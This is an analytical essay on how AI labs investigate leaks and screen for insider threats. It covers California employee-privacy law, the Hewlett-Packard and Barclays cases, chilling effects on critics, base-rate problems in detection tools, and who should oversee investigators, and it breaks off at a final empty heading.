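A company can generally search the accounts and devices it provides, especially if its policies say so. The main rule for an employee's own phone is California's *Labor Code section 980*, which took its present form in 2014. It restricts employers' access to "personal social media", which it defines broadly enough to include text messages, instant messages and email, so Signal chats on a private phone are covered.

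An employer may not require or ask an employee to hand over a username or password for her personal accounts, open them in the employer's presence, or reveal their contents. When investigating an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking, however, the employer may ask her to reveal personal material it reasonably believes to be relevant, as long as it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

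If a lab believes that a researcher sent a model design to a friend on Signal, it may ask for her messages to that friend from the relevant weeks. It would have a much weaker case for requesting all her messages from the past year, and no apparent basis for reading her conversations with her doctor.

The law is less clear on whether an investigator may ask her to unlock the phone and scroll through the chats in front of him. The exception mentions only requests to "divulge" material, so, read literally, the bans on asking for passwords and on asking her to open her accounts in the employer's presence still apply during an investigation. An employer could argue that showing someone a message is one way of divulging it. CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account*, written for employers, says that they can "require" an employee to log in to her accounts or give access to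 them in an investigation. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide also written for employers, says only that they may "ask" her to divulge relevant content. Seyfarth's reading is closer to the words of the statute. Whether the phone checks that OpenAI reportedly made in September 2026 were lawful would depend on what it asked the researchers to do.

A company can't punish an employee for refusing a request that breaks section 980, but the section doesn't protect her if the request was lawful. Most employees in California work at will, so the company could probably dismiss her for not cooperating. The difference between "ask" and "require" then matters less than it seems. She also has to decide on the spot whether the request is lawful, usually without a lawyer. If she refuses and is wrong, she may lose her job and have no claim under this law.

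Enforcement is also weak. Under *CA AB1844*, the bill that created the section, the state's Labor Commissioner is not required to investigate violations, so an employee may have to sue at her own expense. The California constitution also gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against private companies. Courts weigh the seriousness of the intrusion against the company's reasons, so a search for stolen model weights could justify more intrusion than a search for an employee who mocked an executive.

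### Consent when refusal may cost the job

Companies often rely on consent when they look at an employee's personal account. The federal Stored Communications Act makes it an offence to access stored messages without authorisation, but a user of the service can authorise someone else to read messages intended for her. An employee may hand over her password because she wants to help, or because she thinks she will be fired if she refuses.

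In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group*, a federal court in New Jersey considered whether managers were authorised to read a private staff group using an employee's password (Hochberg, 2008). Brian Pietrylo, a server at a Houston's restaurant, had set up an invitation-only MySpace group where staff could complain about work. A manager asked one member, Karen St. Jean, for her password, and she gave it to him. Managers read the group's posts, which included sexual remarks about managers and customers, and the company fired Pietrylo and another server, Doreen Marino. St. Jean testified that nobody had threatened her but that she had expected to get into trouble if she refused. Hochberg wrote that the managers were not authorised if St. Jean had consented only under duress, and left a jury to decide whether she had.

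In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2009), the jury found that managers had knowingly entered the group five times without authorisation, and the judge upheld the verdict. One manager had admitted knowing that St. Jean was very uneasy about having given them her password. The two servers won $2,500 and $903 in lost wages, plus four times those amounts in punitive damages. The total, about $17,000, would not deter an AI lab. The jury rejected the servers' separate claim for invasion of privacy.

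The case doesn't establish that every request from a boss is coercive. The jurors believed St. Jean's testimony, but others might not have. The rulings are unpublished and don't bind courts in California. The act mainly protects messages held by an online service, whereas Signal keeps its messages on users' phones. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that the act doesn't cover texts and photographs stored on a phone, so an employee who unlocked her phone under pressure might have to rely on section 980 or the state constitution.

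The Stored Communications Act can still apply when an employee uses a company device for personal accounts. In a 2013 Ohio case, a manager at Verizon allegedly read a former employee's personal email on a work phone she had returned, and the court held that the act could apply, according to Hunton's *Stored Communications Act can apply to reading personal emails*. Crowell & Moring's *You Looked At What?* describes another ruling that a person who carelessly leaves a login saved on a computer hasn't consented to anyone reading the account. So a company's ownership of a laptop doesn't necessarily give an investigator the right to read a researcher's private email left open on it.

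An employee's consent to a search of her phone would mean more if the company put the request in writing, named the conversations it wanted, gave her a day to see a lawyer, and told her what would happen if she refused. A company that fears she will delete messages overnight could ask her to preserve them, or have an independent examiner copy the phone and release only the relevant chats.

### Hewlett-Packard, 2006

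The computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) found its leaker, but the search badly damaged the company. Its chair, Patricia Dunn, wanted to know which director was talking to the press. A first inquiry in 2005 had failed, and in January 2006 the technology site CNET published an article about a private meeting where the board had discussed strategy. The details were fairly harmless, but HP started a second inquiry, in which the senior lawyer responsible for its ethics programme played a leading part.

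HP's outside investigators hired others who called phone companies, pretended to be customers and obtained those customers' call records, a practice known as pretexting. The targets included directors, employees and nine journalists. Investigators also followed some of them. Posing as an HP insider, they emailed a CNET reporter an attachment containing tracking software, hoping she would forward it to her source.

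The call records pointed to George Keyworth, a director, who admitted at a board meeting in May 2006 that he had spoken to CNET. He reportedly said he would have told the other directors if they had asked. Another director, Thomas Perkins, resigned in protest at how the company had investigated. When HP made the methods public in September, Dunn and Keyworth left the board, and the company's top lawyer resigned soon afterwards.

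California charged Dunn and four others with crimes that included identity theft. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against Dunn, who had said throughout that others had assured her the methods were legal. Three of the other defendants avoided convictions by doing community service. One of the investigators pleaded guilty to federal charges and served three months in prison. HP paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil case. Congress made obtaining phone records by deception a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

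A lab that copied HP's method today would be committing a serious crime. The people at HP who wanted the leaker identified were several steps removed from the people making the calls, and each could assume that someone else had checked the law. An AI lab that hires an outside firm to trace a leak could make the same mistake. HP's investigators did identify the right man, which shows that a search can find the leaker and still be unacceptable.

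### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people who were not punished stay silent because they fear they could be. A company can legitimately want some of that silence. If a dismissal stops an engineer from describing a training method at a party, security has improved. But the dismissal does harm if it also stops her from telling her manager that a test was faked, because she no longer trusts the company to distinguish that report from a leak.

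Surveys suggest that retaliation is common, though they measure it crudely. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79 per cent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. The survey counted whatever employees felt was retaliation, which can include being ignored by colleagues. The size of the increase also makes it doubtful that the survey measured the same thing in both years. The figure covers only people who reported misconduct, so it doesn't show how many others stayed silent.

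Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). They found that 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. With only 40 interviews the percentage is rough, but the reason is informative because a company can create that fear without dismissing anyone.

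*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, provides better evidence that the cost of losing a job affects whether employees speak up. It uses changes in US states' unemployment benefits, which affect how much a dismissed worker loses. When benefits became more generous, employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency. Employers hadn't become more lenient, and there is no obvious reason why workplaces would have become more dangerous at the same time, so some people had apparently been keeping quiet because they couldn't afford to be fired.

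Research on surveillance finds similar caution. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance became public. Visits fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, so most of the people who stopped had nothing to hide. But the study only compares visits before and after the disclosures, and interest in terrorism may have declined for other reasons.

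In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff randomly assigned some of 255 participants to be reminded that the government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to comment if they thought most others disagreed with them, but only among those who considered the surveillance justified. She measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do.

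These effects probably run in the same direction at AI labs, but the numbers don't carry over. A lab's researchers are well paid and other companies want to hire them, so they fear unemployment less than a warehouse worker does. But they may have millions of dollars in unvested shares, and the few labs where they could do similar work might all be wary of a supposed leaker. Wikipedia's readers faced only a remote chance that a government would take an interest in them, whereas a lab employee knows that her employer can read her Slack messages and has recently dismissed colleagues she knew.

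The evidence from inside the labs is mostly testimony. The dismissed researchers claimed in their letter that their former colleagues are afraid to speak. Forlini reports that Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The three are parties to the dispute and no longer worked there when they made these claims. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. This is evidence from people's own actions rather than from others' accounts of them, and it shows that some staff feared consequences well before the latest dismissals, but people who sign a protest letter are not a typical sample.

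In 2026, long after the dismissals of 2024, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, which is also evidence against a general silence among staff. Many others may have kept quiet, and a chilling effect leaves few records. OpenAI could provide some evidence by publishing how many reports its Integrity Line received in each month of 2026. A sharp fall after October would be worrying, but a rise would be harder to interpret because employees who are afraid to use their names may turn to an anonymous channel.

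### Leaks also make companies share less

Employees who never leak can lose out when others do. As it cracked down on leaks, Meta stopped letting staff vote on which questions Zuckerberg should answer at company meetings and ended the chat where they could comment during live presentations, Quartz reports. Zuckerberg told staff that he wanted to talk openly but that there were now things he wouldn't discuss. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said that people who leak hoping to pressure the company are more likely to achieve the opposite. Rosen argued in the memo that leaks demoralise teams and waste their time.

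The executives are defending their own policy, and a leak didn't force Meta to stop the voting. Popular questions can be embarrassing even if they never reach a reporter. But the basic argument is sound, because a manager who expects to read her words in the newspaper will say less. She may discuss the awkward parts of a safety review by phone instead of writing them in a document that 200 people can check. Leaks can also expose colleagues who spoke frankly in a meeting they believed was private, including those who criticised the company.

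An AI lab has particular reason to worry about how leaks and leak investigations affect its staff, because safety staff depend on what other teams choose to tell them. Safety staff will find fewer problems if engineers stop inviting them to meetings for fear of leaks. They will also find fewer if they are afraid to write down what they have found, and a company that searches everyone's messages after each news story gives them reason to be afraid.

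## Telling an insider threat from an objection

No single sign reliably separates a spy from a critic. The most useful facts are what an employee disclosed and to whom, because they largely determine how much harm the disclosure could do. Most other signs fit a frightened or careless employee nearly as well as a thief. If software screens a whole workforce, almost everyone it flags will be innocent of spying, because spies are so rare.

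A company could try to avoid judging motives by dismissing everyone who leaks. That policy makes sense for leaks of model weights but is hard to justify for leaks of a harmless document.

### Seven signs

The content of a disclosure shows what harm it could do. A leaked training method could help a rival or a hostile state, while a complaint about skipped tests usually couldn't. Content is weaker evidence of the leaker's motive. A safety critic might share a report on how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack, but a foreign intelligence service would want it too, because it explains how to get past the model's safeguards.

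The recipient of a leak is a clue to the employee's motive. A leak to a rival company suggests theft, and one to a regulator suggests a warning. But managers may regard any outsider as hostile. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *FDA Whistleblowers’ Complaint Sparks OSC Guidance Memo on Electronic Surveillance*, employees of the US Food and Drug Administration alleged in 2012 that officials had targeted them with spyware. The employees had told the New York Times and two government watchdogs, whose job is to hear such complaints, about unsafe medical devices. A harmless-looking recipient can also mislead investigators, since a foreign intelligence service could pose as a safety research group.

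Payment from a rival is strong evidence of theft, but money alone isn't, because the SEC pays awards to some whistleblowers who report their employers. The lack of a payment doesn't rule out theft either, since a person who spies out of conviction may take no money. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances and ideology among insiders' possible motives.

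An employee who removes sensitive details before sharing a document, as Leopold Aschenbrenner says he did, has probably tried to limit the harm. But someone who deletes the word "confidential" and a project's code name may be trying to get the file past software that blocks marked documents. Investigators who have both the original and the edited version can check whether the employee removed the dangerous parts or only the labels.

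Critics often complain inside the company before they go outside it, and a thief usually has no reason to. If an employee reported a danger in March and disclosed evidence of the same danger in June, the disclosure looks like a second attempt to get an answer. Investigators can infer much less from the absence of a complaint, because an honest employee may have seen a colleague lose her job after using the official channel, or may believe that the executive who would read the complaint caused the problem.

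An employee who hides their communications may be a spy or a frightened critic. The three employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). People in that position might use disappearing messages to keep managers from reading their conversations, even if they had leaked nothing. A lack of concealment doesn't rule out theft, because a thief who takes only documents she needs for her job, through her normal account, has nothing to hide until she hands them over.

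Bulk copying suggests theft because a warning rarely requires thousands of pages. But an employee who expects to be fired may copy a year of email to prove that she raised concerns. Linwei Ding gave Google a similar explanation, so investigators can't simply accept it. Alarms based on volume also miss an insider who takes one critical item, such as the plans for a chip, as *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) points out.

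Several signs together are more convincing than one, but investigators can easily count the same fact more than once. Suppose a researcher messages a friend at a safety group from her own phone. The recipient is an outsider, the app is encrypted, and the company has no copy of the conversation. An investigator could list these as three signs of a threat, but they all follow from her decision to message a friend privately.

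Investigators can often establish from records what an employee disclosed, how much and to whom, and these facts show how much harm the disclosure could do. Evidence of motive includes whether the employee gained from the disclosure, redacted any of the material, had complained earlier or concealed what they did. Interpreting this evidence leaves much more room for an investigator's prejudices.

### Why a screen flags so many critics

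Companies also run software that flags unusual behaviour, to find insider threats before anything leaks. In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 employees, including five spies and 200 critics who are in touch with people outside the company. The software flags 90 per cent of the spies, 10 per cent of the critics and 2 per cent of everyone else.

| Group | Employees | Share flagged | Number flagged |
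|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Critics in touch with outsiders | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Everyone else | 4,795 | 2% | 95.9 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2.4% | 120.4 |

The software flags about 120 people, of whom 4 or 5 are spies, so a flagged employee has roughly a 1 in 27 chance of being a spy. Critics make up 4 per cent of the staff but 17 per cent of the people flagged. This can happen even if nobody at the company dislikes critics, because critics write to outsiders, use encrypted apps and read about other teams' projects, as spies do.

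The effect grows if the company investigates everyone on the list and dismisses anyone who has ever leaked. Suppose half of the 20 flagged critics once sent an outsider something they shouldn't have. The company would dismiss ten critics and at most five spies, along with any leakers it found among the other 96 people. A critic who had leaked would have been five times as likely to be investigated as an ordinary colleague who had leaked the same thing, even though the company could truthfully say that it had treated everyone it investigated alike.

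Better software could skew the list even further toward critics. If the company's screen flagged only 0.2 per cent of ordinary employees, the list would shrink to about 34 people, 20 of them critics. Fewer ordinary employees would come under suspicion and investigators would waste less time, but most of the remaining suspects would now be critics. To fix that, the software would have to distinguish a researcher who talks to a safety group from one who talks to a foreign agent, even though their outward behaviour may be nearly identical.

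The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation for polygraph tests at US security agencies. In a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 with ten spies, between 95 and 99.5 per cent of those who failed would be innocent of spying, depending on how strictly the agency set the pass mark. The council assumed the test was more accurate than it thought polygraphs were in practice, and said the result would hold for any method of similar accuracy.

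The same kind of test is much more useful after a known incident, when investigators have a few plausible suspects. In one of the council's examples, a person who failed had an 81 per cent chance of being guilty if half of the people tested were guilty, but a 0.4 per cent chance if one in a thousand was. This favours investigating particular leaks over constantly screening everyone, though doing so helps critics only if investigators choose the suspects fairly.

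The council also thought that unauthorised disclosure, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. A lab that searches for leakers will therefore catch more people than one that searches for spies, and more of its suspicions will be correct, but most of the people it catches won't be working for an outside party.

### How accurate detection is in practice

Google has used a system called Facade to look for insider threats since 2018. When an employee opens a document, Facade compares a profile of the employee with a profile of the document. The employee's profile is based on the people she meets, reviews code with and shares a manager with, and the document's is based on who has opened it before. If her colleagues aren't the sort of people who normally open such documents, Facade gives the access a high score and an analyst may review it. Google has few real attacks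 to learn from, so it trains the system on ordinary activity and on artificial examples that pair one employee's profile with a document that someone else opened.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade on fifteen Google employees who volunteered to pose as attackers for two weeks. Some looked for unpublished AI research and model weights. Analysts checking the ten most suspicious people each day would have found three or four of the fifteen, assuming they recognised every attacker they checked. They would have made about 140 checks in total, nearly all of them on innocent people, even though the test included an unusually large number of attackers.

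That is still a good result for a company with more than 100,000 employees. Facade is far more selective than the invented screen, which flags 2 per cent of ordinary staff. Google needs that selectivity because, as Kantchelian and colleagues note, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on ten million daily events would produce 10,000 alerts a day. But being this selective also made Facade miss most of the volunteers.

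Facade also can't detect an employee who misuses files that are relevant to her own work. This may help explain why Google took so long to notice Ding, an engineer who copied documents about systems related to his own work. A safety researcher who opens another team's security plans to check whether the company is keeping a promise could appear more suspicious in such a system than a thief who stays within his own project.

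Google says it leaves personal accounts and private meetings out of the data, and checks that certain categories of employees aren't over-represented among the people detected. A lab could run the same check for critics, but it would first need a list of its critics, which would be dangerous to keep.

AI models can also read messages and logs directly. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. In an early period when nobody had done anything wrong, most of the models flagged one of the 48 employees (2 per cent). One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39 (81 per cent).

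In the simulation, a malicious insider called Jax tricked his colleague Chris over the phone and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models detected the trick, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified Chris as the victim because the login came from an unfamiliar device while he was working normally on his own device. Newer models would probably make this mistake less often.

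The test's definition of a threat is also a problem, and better reasoning wouldn't fix it. Another simulated employee, Tasha, is "disgruntled". She writes passive-aggressive messages, reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours, but she doesn't send anything out of the company. All ten models flagged her, and Flynt scored this as correct. A worried safety researcher might behave much the same way. Jax kept his messages deliberately neutral, and two models that detected Tasha's tone found nothing odd about his. Software that looks for resentment will tend to flag people who show it and miss competent spies, who won't.

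Some researchers also look for resentment outside the company. *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) tests whether AI models can find signs of insider threats in employer reviews on job sites.

Statistics about past spies can make such signs look more reliable than they are. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a training document from the US military's information technology agency, cites a report that 80 per cent of known American spies had shown behaviour of security concern. That figure is hard to use without knowing how many loyal employees behave the same way. If one in ten did, a company with 5,000 staff and five spies that screened for this behaviour would flag four spies and about 500 loyal employees.

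Many published accuracy figures come from CERT, a widely used set of artificial records about an imaginary organisation. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports detecting about 97 per cent of threats in one version of it, with false alarms in about 5 per cent of innocent cases. If that meant 5 per cent of innocent employees, the invented lab would have around 240 innocent suspects, twice as many as in the example. Kantchelian and colleagues think results from CERT are too optimistic, because its innocent employees behave more predictably than real ones.

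Existing methods for detecting insider threats did worse on a harder simulation. *Chimera* (2025) used AI agents to play the staff of technology, financial and medical organisations. Flynt reports that existing methods scored an average of 0.83 on its data, compared with 0.99 on the CERT dataset. Missed threats and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect.

A company can reduce false alarms by making its screen less sensitive, but it will then miss more threats. One simple method in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) raised fewer than one false alarm every two days on CERT data and caught almost nobody. Accuracy figures can hide missed threats. The test data in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) had 381 ordinary log entries and four that showed an insider threat, so a program that always answered "no threat"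 would have been 99 per cent accurate.

No public study seems to have measured how often these systems flag critics at an AI lab, so the 10 per cent in the example is a guess. The 90 per cent for spies is probably too high. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, leading AI developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. If the screen in the example caught only a quarter of the spies, it would flag about one spy and still flag 20 critics.

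### The case for dismissing every leaker

Since motives are so hard to establish, a company might decide to ignore them. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. Some of a lab's secrets are dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Disclosing a dangerous secret does the same damage whatever the employee's motive.
3. If a good motive excused a leak, spies and careless employees would claim to have had one, and the company often couldn't disprove it.
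4. Employees will keep secrets reliably only if they know that the rule has no exceptions.
5. The company should therefore dismiss everyone who leaks.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) compares the threats AI labs face to those defence contractors face, and counts insiders among the most serious risks to model weights.

A leaked training method is equally useful to a rival whether the employee sold it or sent it to the wrong address. Motive does affect what happens next, since a paid spy, unlike an employee who mistyped an address, will look for more secrets. US government policy gives little weight to motive. According to the *NITAM Briefing Script*, a text for training defence staff, a presidential memorandum lists unauthorised disclosure of classified information as a threat alongside espionage and violence. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020)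 puts espionage in a different category from the disclosure of information that the insider believed should be public.

The third premise is a good reason to distrust what employees say about their own motives, but investigators should still consider facts they can check, such as which document left the company and who received it. Even if a spy claims to care about safety, investigators can see that he leaked a file of model weights rather than a complaint about skipped tests.

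The fourth premise can't be literally true, because the law makes exceptions for protected disclosures. A rule that sounds absolute may also discourage lawful reports. POGO's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* describes a US Energy Department poster that read "every leak makes us weak" without mentioning that the law protects some disclosures. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, later warned agencies that reporting whistleblowers to insider threat programmes "creates a false impression that they have engaged in misconduct".

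Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would go too far. The first premise is that some secrets are dangerous, but the conclusion covers every secret. Shortly before Meta dismissed about twenty employees for leaking in 2025, someone gave the media a recording of a staff meeting in which Mark Zuckerberg admitted that he hadn't taken TikTok seriously, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Fires 20 Employees for Leaking Private Meetings* (2025). Meta may reasonably want private meetings, but this leak embarrassed an executive and endangered nobody, so an argument based on dangerous secrets can't justify dismissing someone for it.

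Defenders of the strict rule could argue that employees are bad judges of what is dangerous. A researcher may not realise, for example, that a harmless-looking chart reveals how much computing power a model used. That is a sensible reason to require permission before sharing anything, but a company can enforce the requirement with a warning when the document turns out to be harmless.

The strict rule also depends on equal enforcement, which is difficult. A company dismisses only the leakers it finds, and whom it finds depends on where it looks. If its software flags critics more often than other people, critics will lose their jobs more often even though the penalty is the same for everyone. Executives also have an advantage because they can often authorize their own disclosures or get permission afterwards.

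Dismissing employees for every leak can also make secrets less safe. If an employee would be fired for sending a friend a plan whether or not she redacted it, the rule gives her no reason to redact it. Someone who emailed a file to the wrong person would have a strong reason to keep quiet, even though the company could limit the damage if it heard within the hour. If Jasmine Wang did report her own mistake promptly, as she says, her dismissal gives her former colleagues a reason to hide theirs.

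A better rule would set penalties in advance, based on what was disclosed and who was likely to receive it, and would ignore the employee's opinions and stated motives. Deliberately disclosing weights or an important training method would lead to dismissal. Disclosing a harmless document would lead to a warning the first time. The rule would exempt protected disclosures and treat honest mistakes more leniently, especially if the employee reported them. Its main weakness is that someone has to judge how harmful a disclosure was, and a manager who dislikes a critic can exaggerate the harm. Supporters of the strict rule are right that discretion makes retaliation easier. Written categories with examples would reduce that discretion but not remove it.

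### Four thought experiments

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer and tells him to pose as a safety critic. He files two internal complaints and signs an open letter. Then he sends a training method to a "safety researcher" who is his handler. He appears to have used internal channels, chosen a well-meaning recipient and gained nothing. A company that excused sincere critics might not punish him. Under either the strict or the graded rule he would lose his job, because he disclosed a training method. The graded rule would do worse than the strict one if he had first leaked a harmless document to test the company's reaction, since he would get a warning and keep his job.

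The possibility that a spy might pose as a critic doesn't justify treating complaints as suspicious. If one of the five spies in the invented lab did so, 200 of the 201 apparent critics would still be genuine. The spy's complaints might also be correct, and if so, the company should fix the problems they describe.

In the second case, a sincere critic gives a reporter the full design of a new model because she believes the design makes the model's reasoning impossible to monitor. The reporter publishes only a general description, but the newspaper now has files that a rival or a hostile state would want, and its computers are probably easier to break into than the lab's. The company can fairly dismiss her, because she could have told the reporter about the monitoring problem without handing over the design, or taken the design to her own lawyer. But she isn't a spy, and the company shouldn't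 call her one. Dismissing her also doesn't address her warning, which may be right.

Her case is harder if she had already tried the board and the regulator and if nobody would believe her without the design. The public might then be better off because she broke the rule, even though the company would have good reason to keep it.

A third employee removes the sensitive details from a draft safety plan and sends it to a friend at a research group for comments. Under the strict rule, she would be fired. Under the graded rule, she would get a warning, or perhaps just a reminder to ask first. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, but adds that this doesn't make it right to fire people for them. The company has reason to object because the friend has no duty to keep the draft safe, but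 the penalty should be small because the risk is small.

Managers could test their own fairness by imagining that the draft had praised the company's safety work. If they would have given only a reminder in that case, they are punishing the researcher for their opinion.

Finally, a vice-president tells a journalist, without permission, that the lab's next model has beaten a rival's and will launch in two weeks. He wants good publicity, and he owns a lot of shares. The news helps the rival plan its response, so it probably does the company more harm than the redacted draft did. Under the strict rule he should lose his job. The graded rule would treat him like an engineer who had revealed the same date. The chief executive may be tempted to say afterwards that the vice-president had permission. But if the company lets him off because it liked the article, it can't truthfully tell the researcher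 with the redacted draft that it dismisses everyone who leaks.

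## Who should investigate, and who should oversee the investigators

A lab's security team is usually best placed to find out who leaked a document. But an executive whom the suspect has criticised should not control the search or the punishment. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays ignored the advice of senior colleagues and used the bank's security team to look for the author of a letter that criticised him. Even if the security team is independent of executives, someone has to oversee it, because it can read everyone's messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on raising concerns, but these leave much of the power with company insiders.

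### The conflict of interest

Suppose a researcher writes a memo claiming that the chief executive overruled the safety testers, and a newspaper quotes it. The chief executive has a legitimate reason to want the leaker found. He also has a personal reason to hope it was the researcher, since firing the researcher would discredit the memo. If the head of security reports to him, she knows which result he prefers, even if he never gives an improper order.

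An executive who oversees leak investigators can influence their work before there is a suspect. He can ask every week about a leak that embarrassed him and never mention one that flattered the company. He can also fund a wide search in one case and not in another. As a result, an investigator can handle every case fairly and still catch mostly critics.

Other people can have the same conflict of interest. A human resources manager who once reprimanded the researcher will want the reprimand to look justified. Directors have a conflict if the memo accuses them of ignoring a danger. A conflict is a good reason to let someone else decide, even though it doesn't mean the person will act badly.

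### Barclays

In June 2016 a Barclays director received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer, who claimed to be a long-term shareholder, raised concerns about a newly appointed banker and about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. Three days later a second letter, apparently from a group of Barclays employees, made similar points.

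Staley thought the letters were a malicious campaign against the banker and against his own plan to hire from competitors. On June 28 he asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the first letter. At a meeting the next day with the heads of compliance, legal and human resources, colleagues told him not to try, because the letters might count as whistleblowing. He accepted this, and the search stopped.

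On July 8 the compliance department told him by phone that the complaints about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2018), he wrongly took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the first letter as a whistleblower's report, and he didn't ask. Three days later he told the security team that he had clearance to go ahead. Through contacts in the United States, the team learned when and where someone had bought the postage and what it cost, but it couldn't get video footage of the buyer. Personnel Today reports that the bank had sought help from the US Postal Service. The team never identified the author.

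In 2018 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, fined Staley a total of £642,430. Each set its penalty at 10 per cent of his relevant annual income, then took off 30 per cent because he settled early. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. New York's financial regulator later fined the bank $15 million.

The British regulators found that Staley had failed to act with due care, but they did not find that he had lacked integrity. He seems to have sincerely believed that he was protecting a colleague from a smear. The Prudential Regulation Authority objected that he was a subject of the complaint and a witness to parts of it, and had let his own interest override his objectivity. An AI executive who sincerely believes that a critic is endangering the company could make the same mistake.

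Barclays already had a sensible rule that staff could try to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the whistleblowing team had found the allegations false and malicious. In practice, the compliance department made that decision, but the security team apparently took the chief executive's word that he had clearance. If the team had needed written confirmation from compliance, it would probably never have resumed the search.

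The regulators also required Barclays to report every year until the end of 2020 on any whistleblowing cases involving senior managers and any attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers. American AI labs have no regulator that approves their senior managers and can fine them personally for such attempts.

### Could an independent security team silence critics?

After Barclays, it is tempting to make a lab's security team completely independent of management. A sceptic could object as follows:

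1. To find spies, a security team has to read logs, files and sometimes private messages.
2. It therefore learns who has complained, who is looking for another job and who is ill.
3. Its accusation can end a career, since other labs may not want to hire a suspected leaker.
4. If the team is fully independent of management, no executive can overrule it or replace its head.
5. If nobody else can review its work either, nobody can correct its mistakes or stop it from abusing its power.
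6. An independent security team could therefore silence critics itself.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is too strong as a general rule, since Anthropic hired Pavel Izmailov after OpenAI dismissed him, but the risk is real. The team may also have its own motive, because an employee who says that the company guards its model weights badly is criticising the people who guard them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo made that criticism, so an independent head of security might have resented it more than Sam Altman did.

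J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years and kept files on politicians and activists, which made presidents reluctant to remove him. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. A lab's security team has far less power than the FBI, but it can learn more about an employee's working life than most police officers could.

The argument's weak point is its fifth premise, because a team can be independent of the executives and still answer to someone else. Internal auditors, for example, often report to a committee of the board rather than to the finance chief whose accounts they check. A lab can also divide the work so that the people who search messages don't choose the penalty.

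The sceptic could answer that a reviewer sees only the file the investigators put together. The lab could address this by automatically recording every search the investigators run, giving the reviewer those records, and letting the accused employee speak to the reviewer directly. Someone would still have to oversee the reviewer, but a reviewer who can't read staff messages or dismiss anyone is much less dangerous than a security team that can do both.

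Making the security team completely independent of executives would also be impractical, because they need its advice daily and have to pay for its work. A narrower rule would address most of the danger by having the team report to management normally, but to a board committee whenever the suspect had criticised an executive or the leaked document contained criticism of one.

### The US order on insider threats

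Since October 2011, The White House's *Executive Order 13587*, issued after WikiLeaks published secret government documents, has required US agencies with classified computer networks to run insider threat programmes. Earlier in 2011, the White House budget office had recommended monitoring things like employees' "grumpiness" to find potential leakers, according to *Obama's New Executive Order Has More Balance than Initial Post-WikiLeaks Response* by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO thought the order was an improvement.

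Section 7(e) of the order forbids the programmes from trying to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The ban on detection is the most useful part, because it applies even if nobody means to punish the whistleblower. A lab could similarly forbid its investigators from looking for whoever wrote to the attorney general.

The rule is harder to apply when investigators don't yet know what kind of disclosure they are looking at. While looking for a newspaper's source, for example, they might find that an employee lawfully sent the same document to a regulator. The order doesn't cover what they should do next. A lab could require them to stop reading, tell the reviewer and keep the discovery from the employee's managers.

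Under Section 7(i), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so an employee can't sue under it if a programme targets her. Section 7(e) hasn't stopped agencies from discouraging lawful reports either, as the Energy Department did with its poster against leaks. In 2013 the newspaper group McClatchy reported that a Defense Department strategy for its programme had called leaking "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". These examples don't show how often programmes have targeted lawful whistleblowers, and there seems to be no public count.

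### Outside review for intelligence staff

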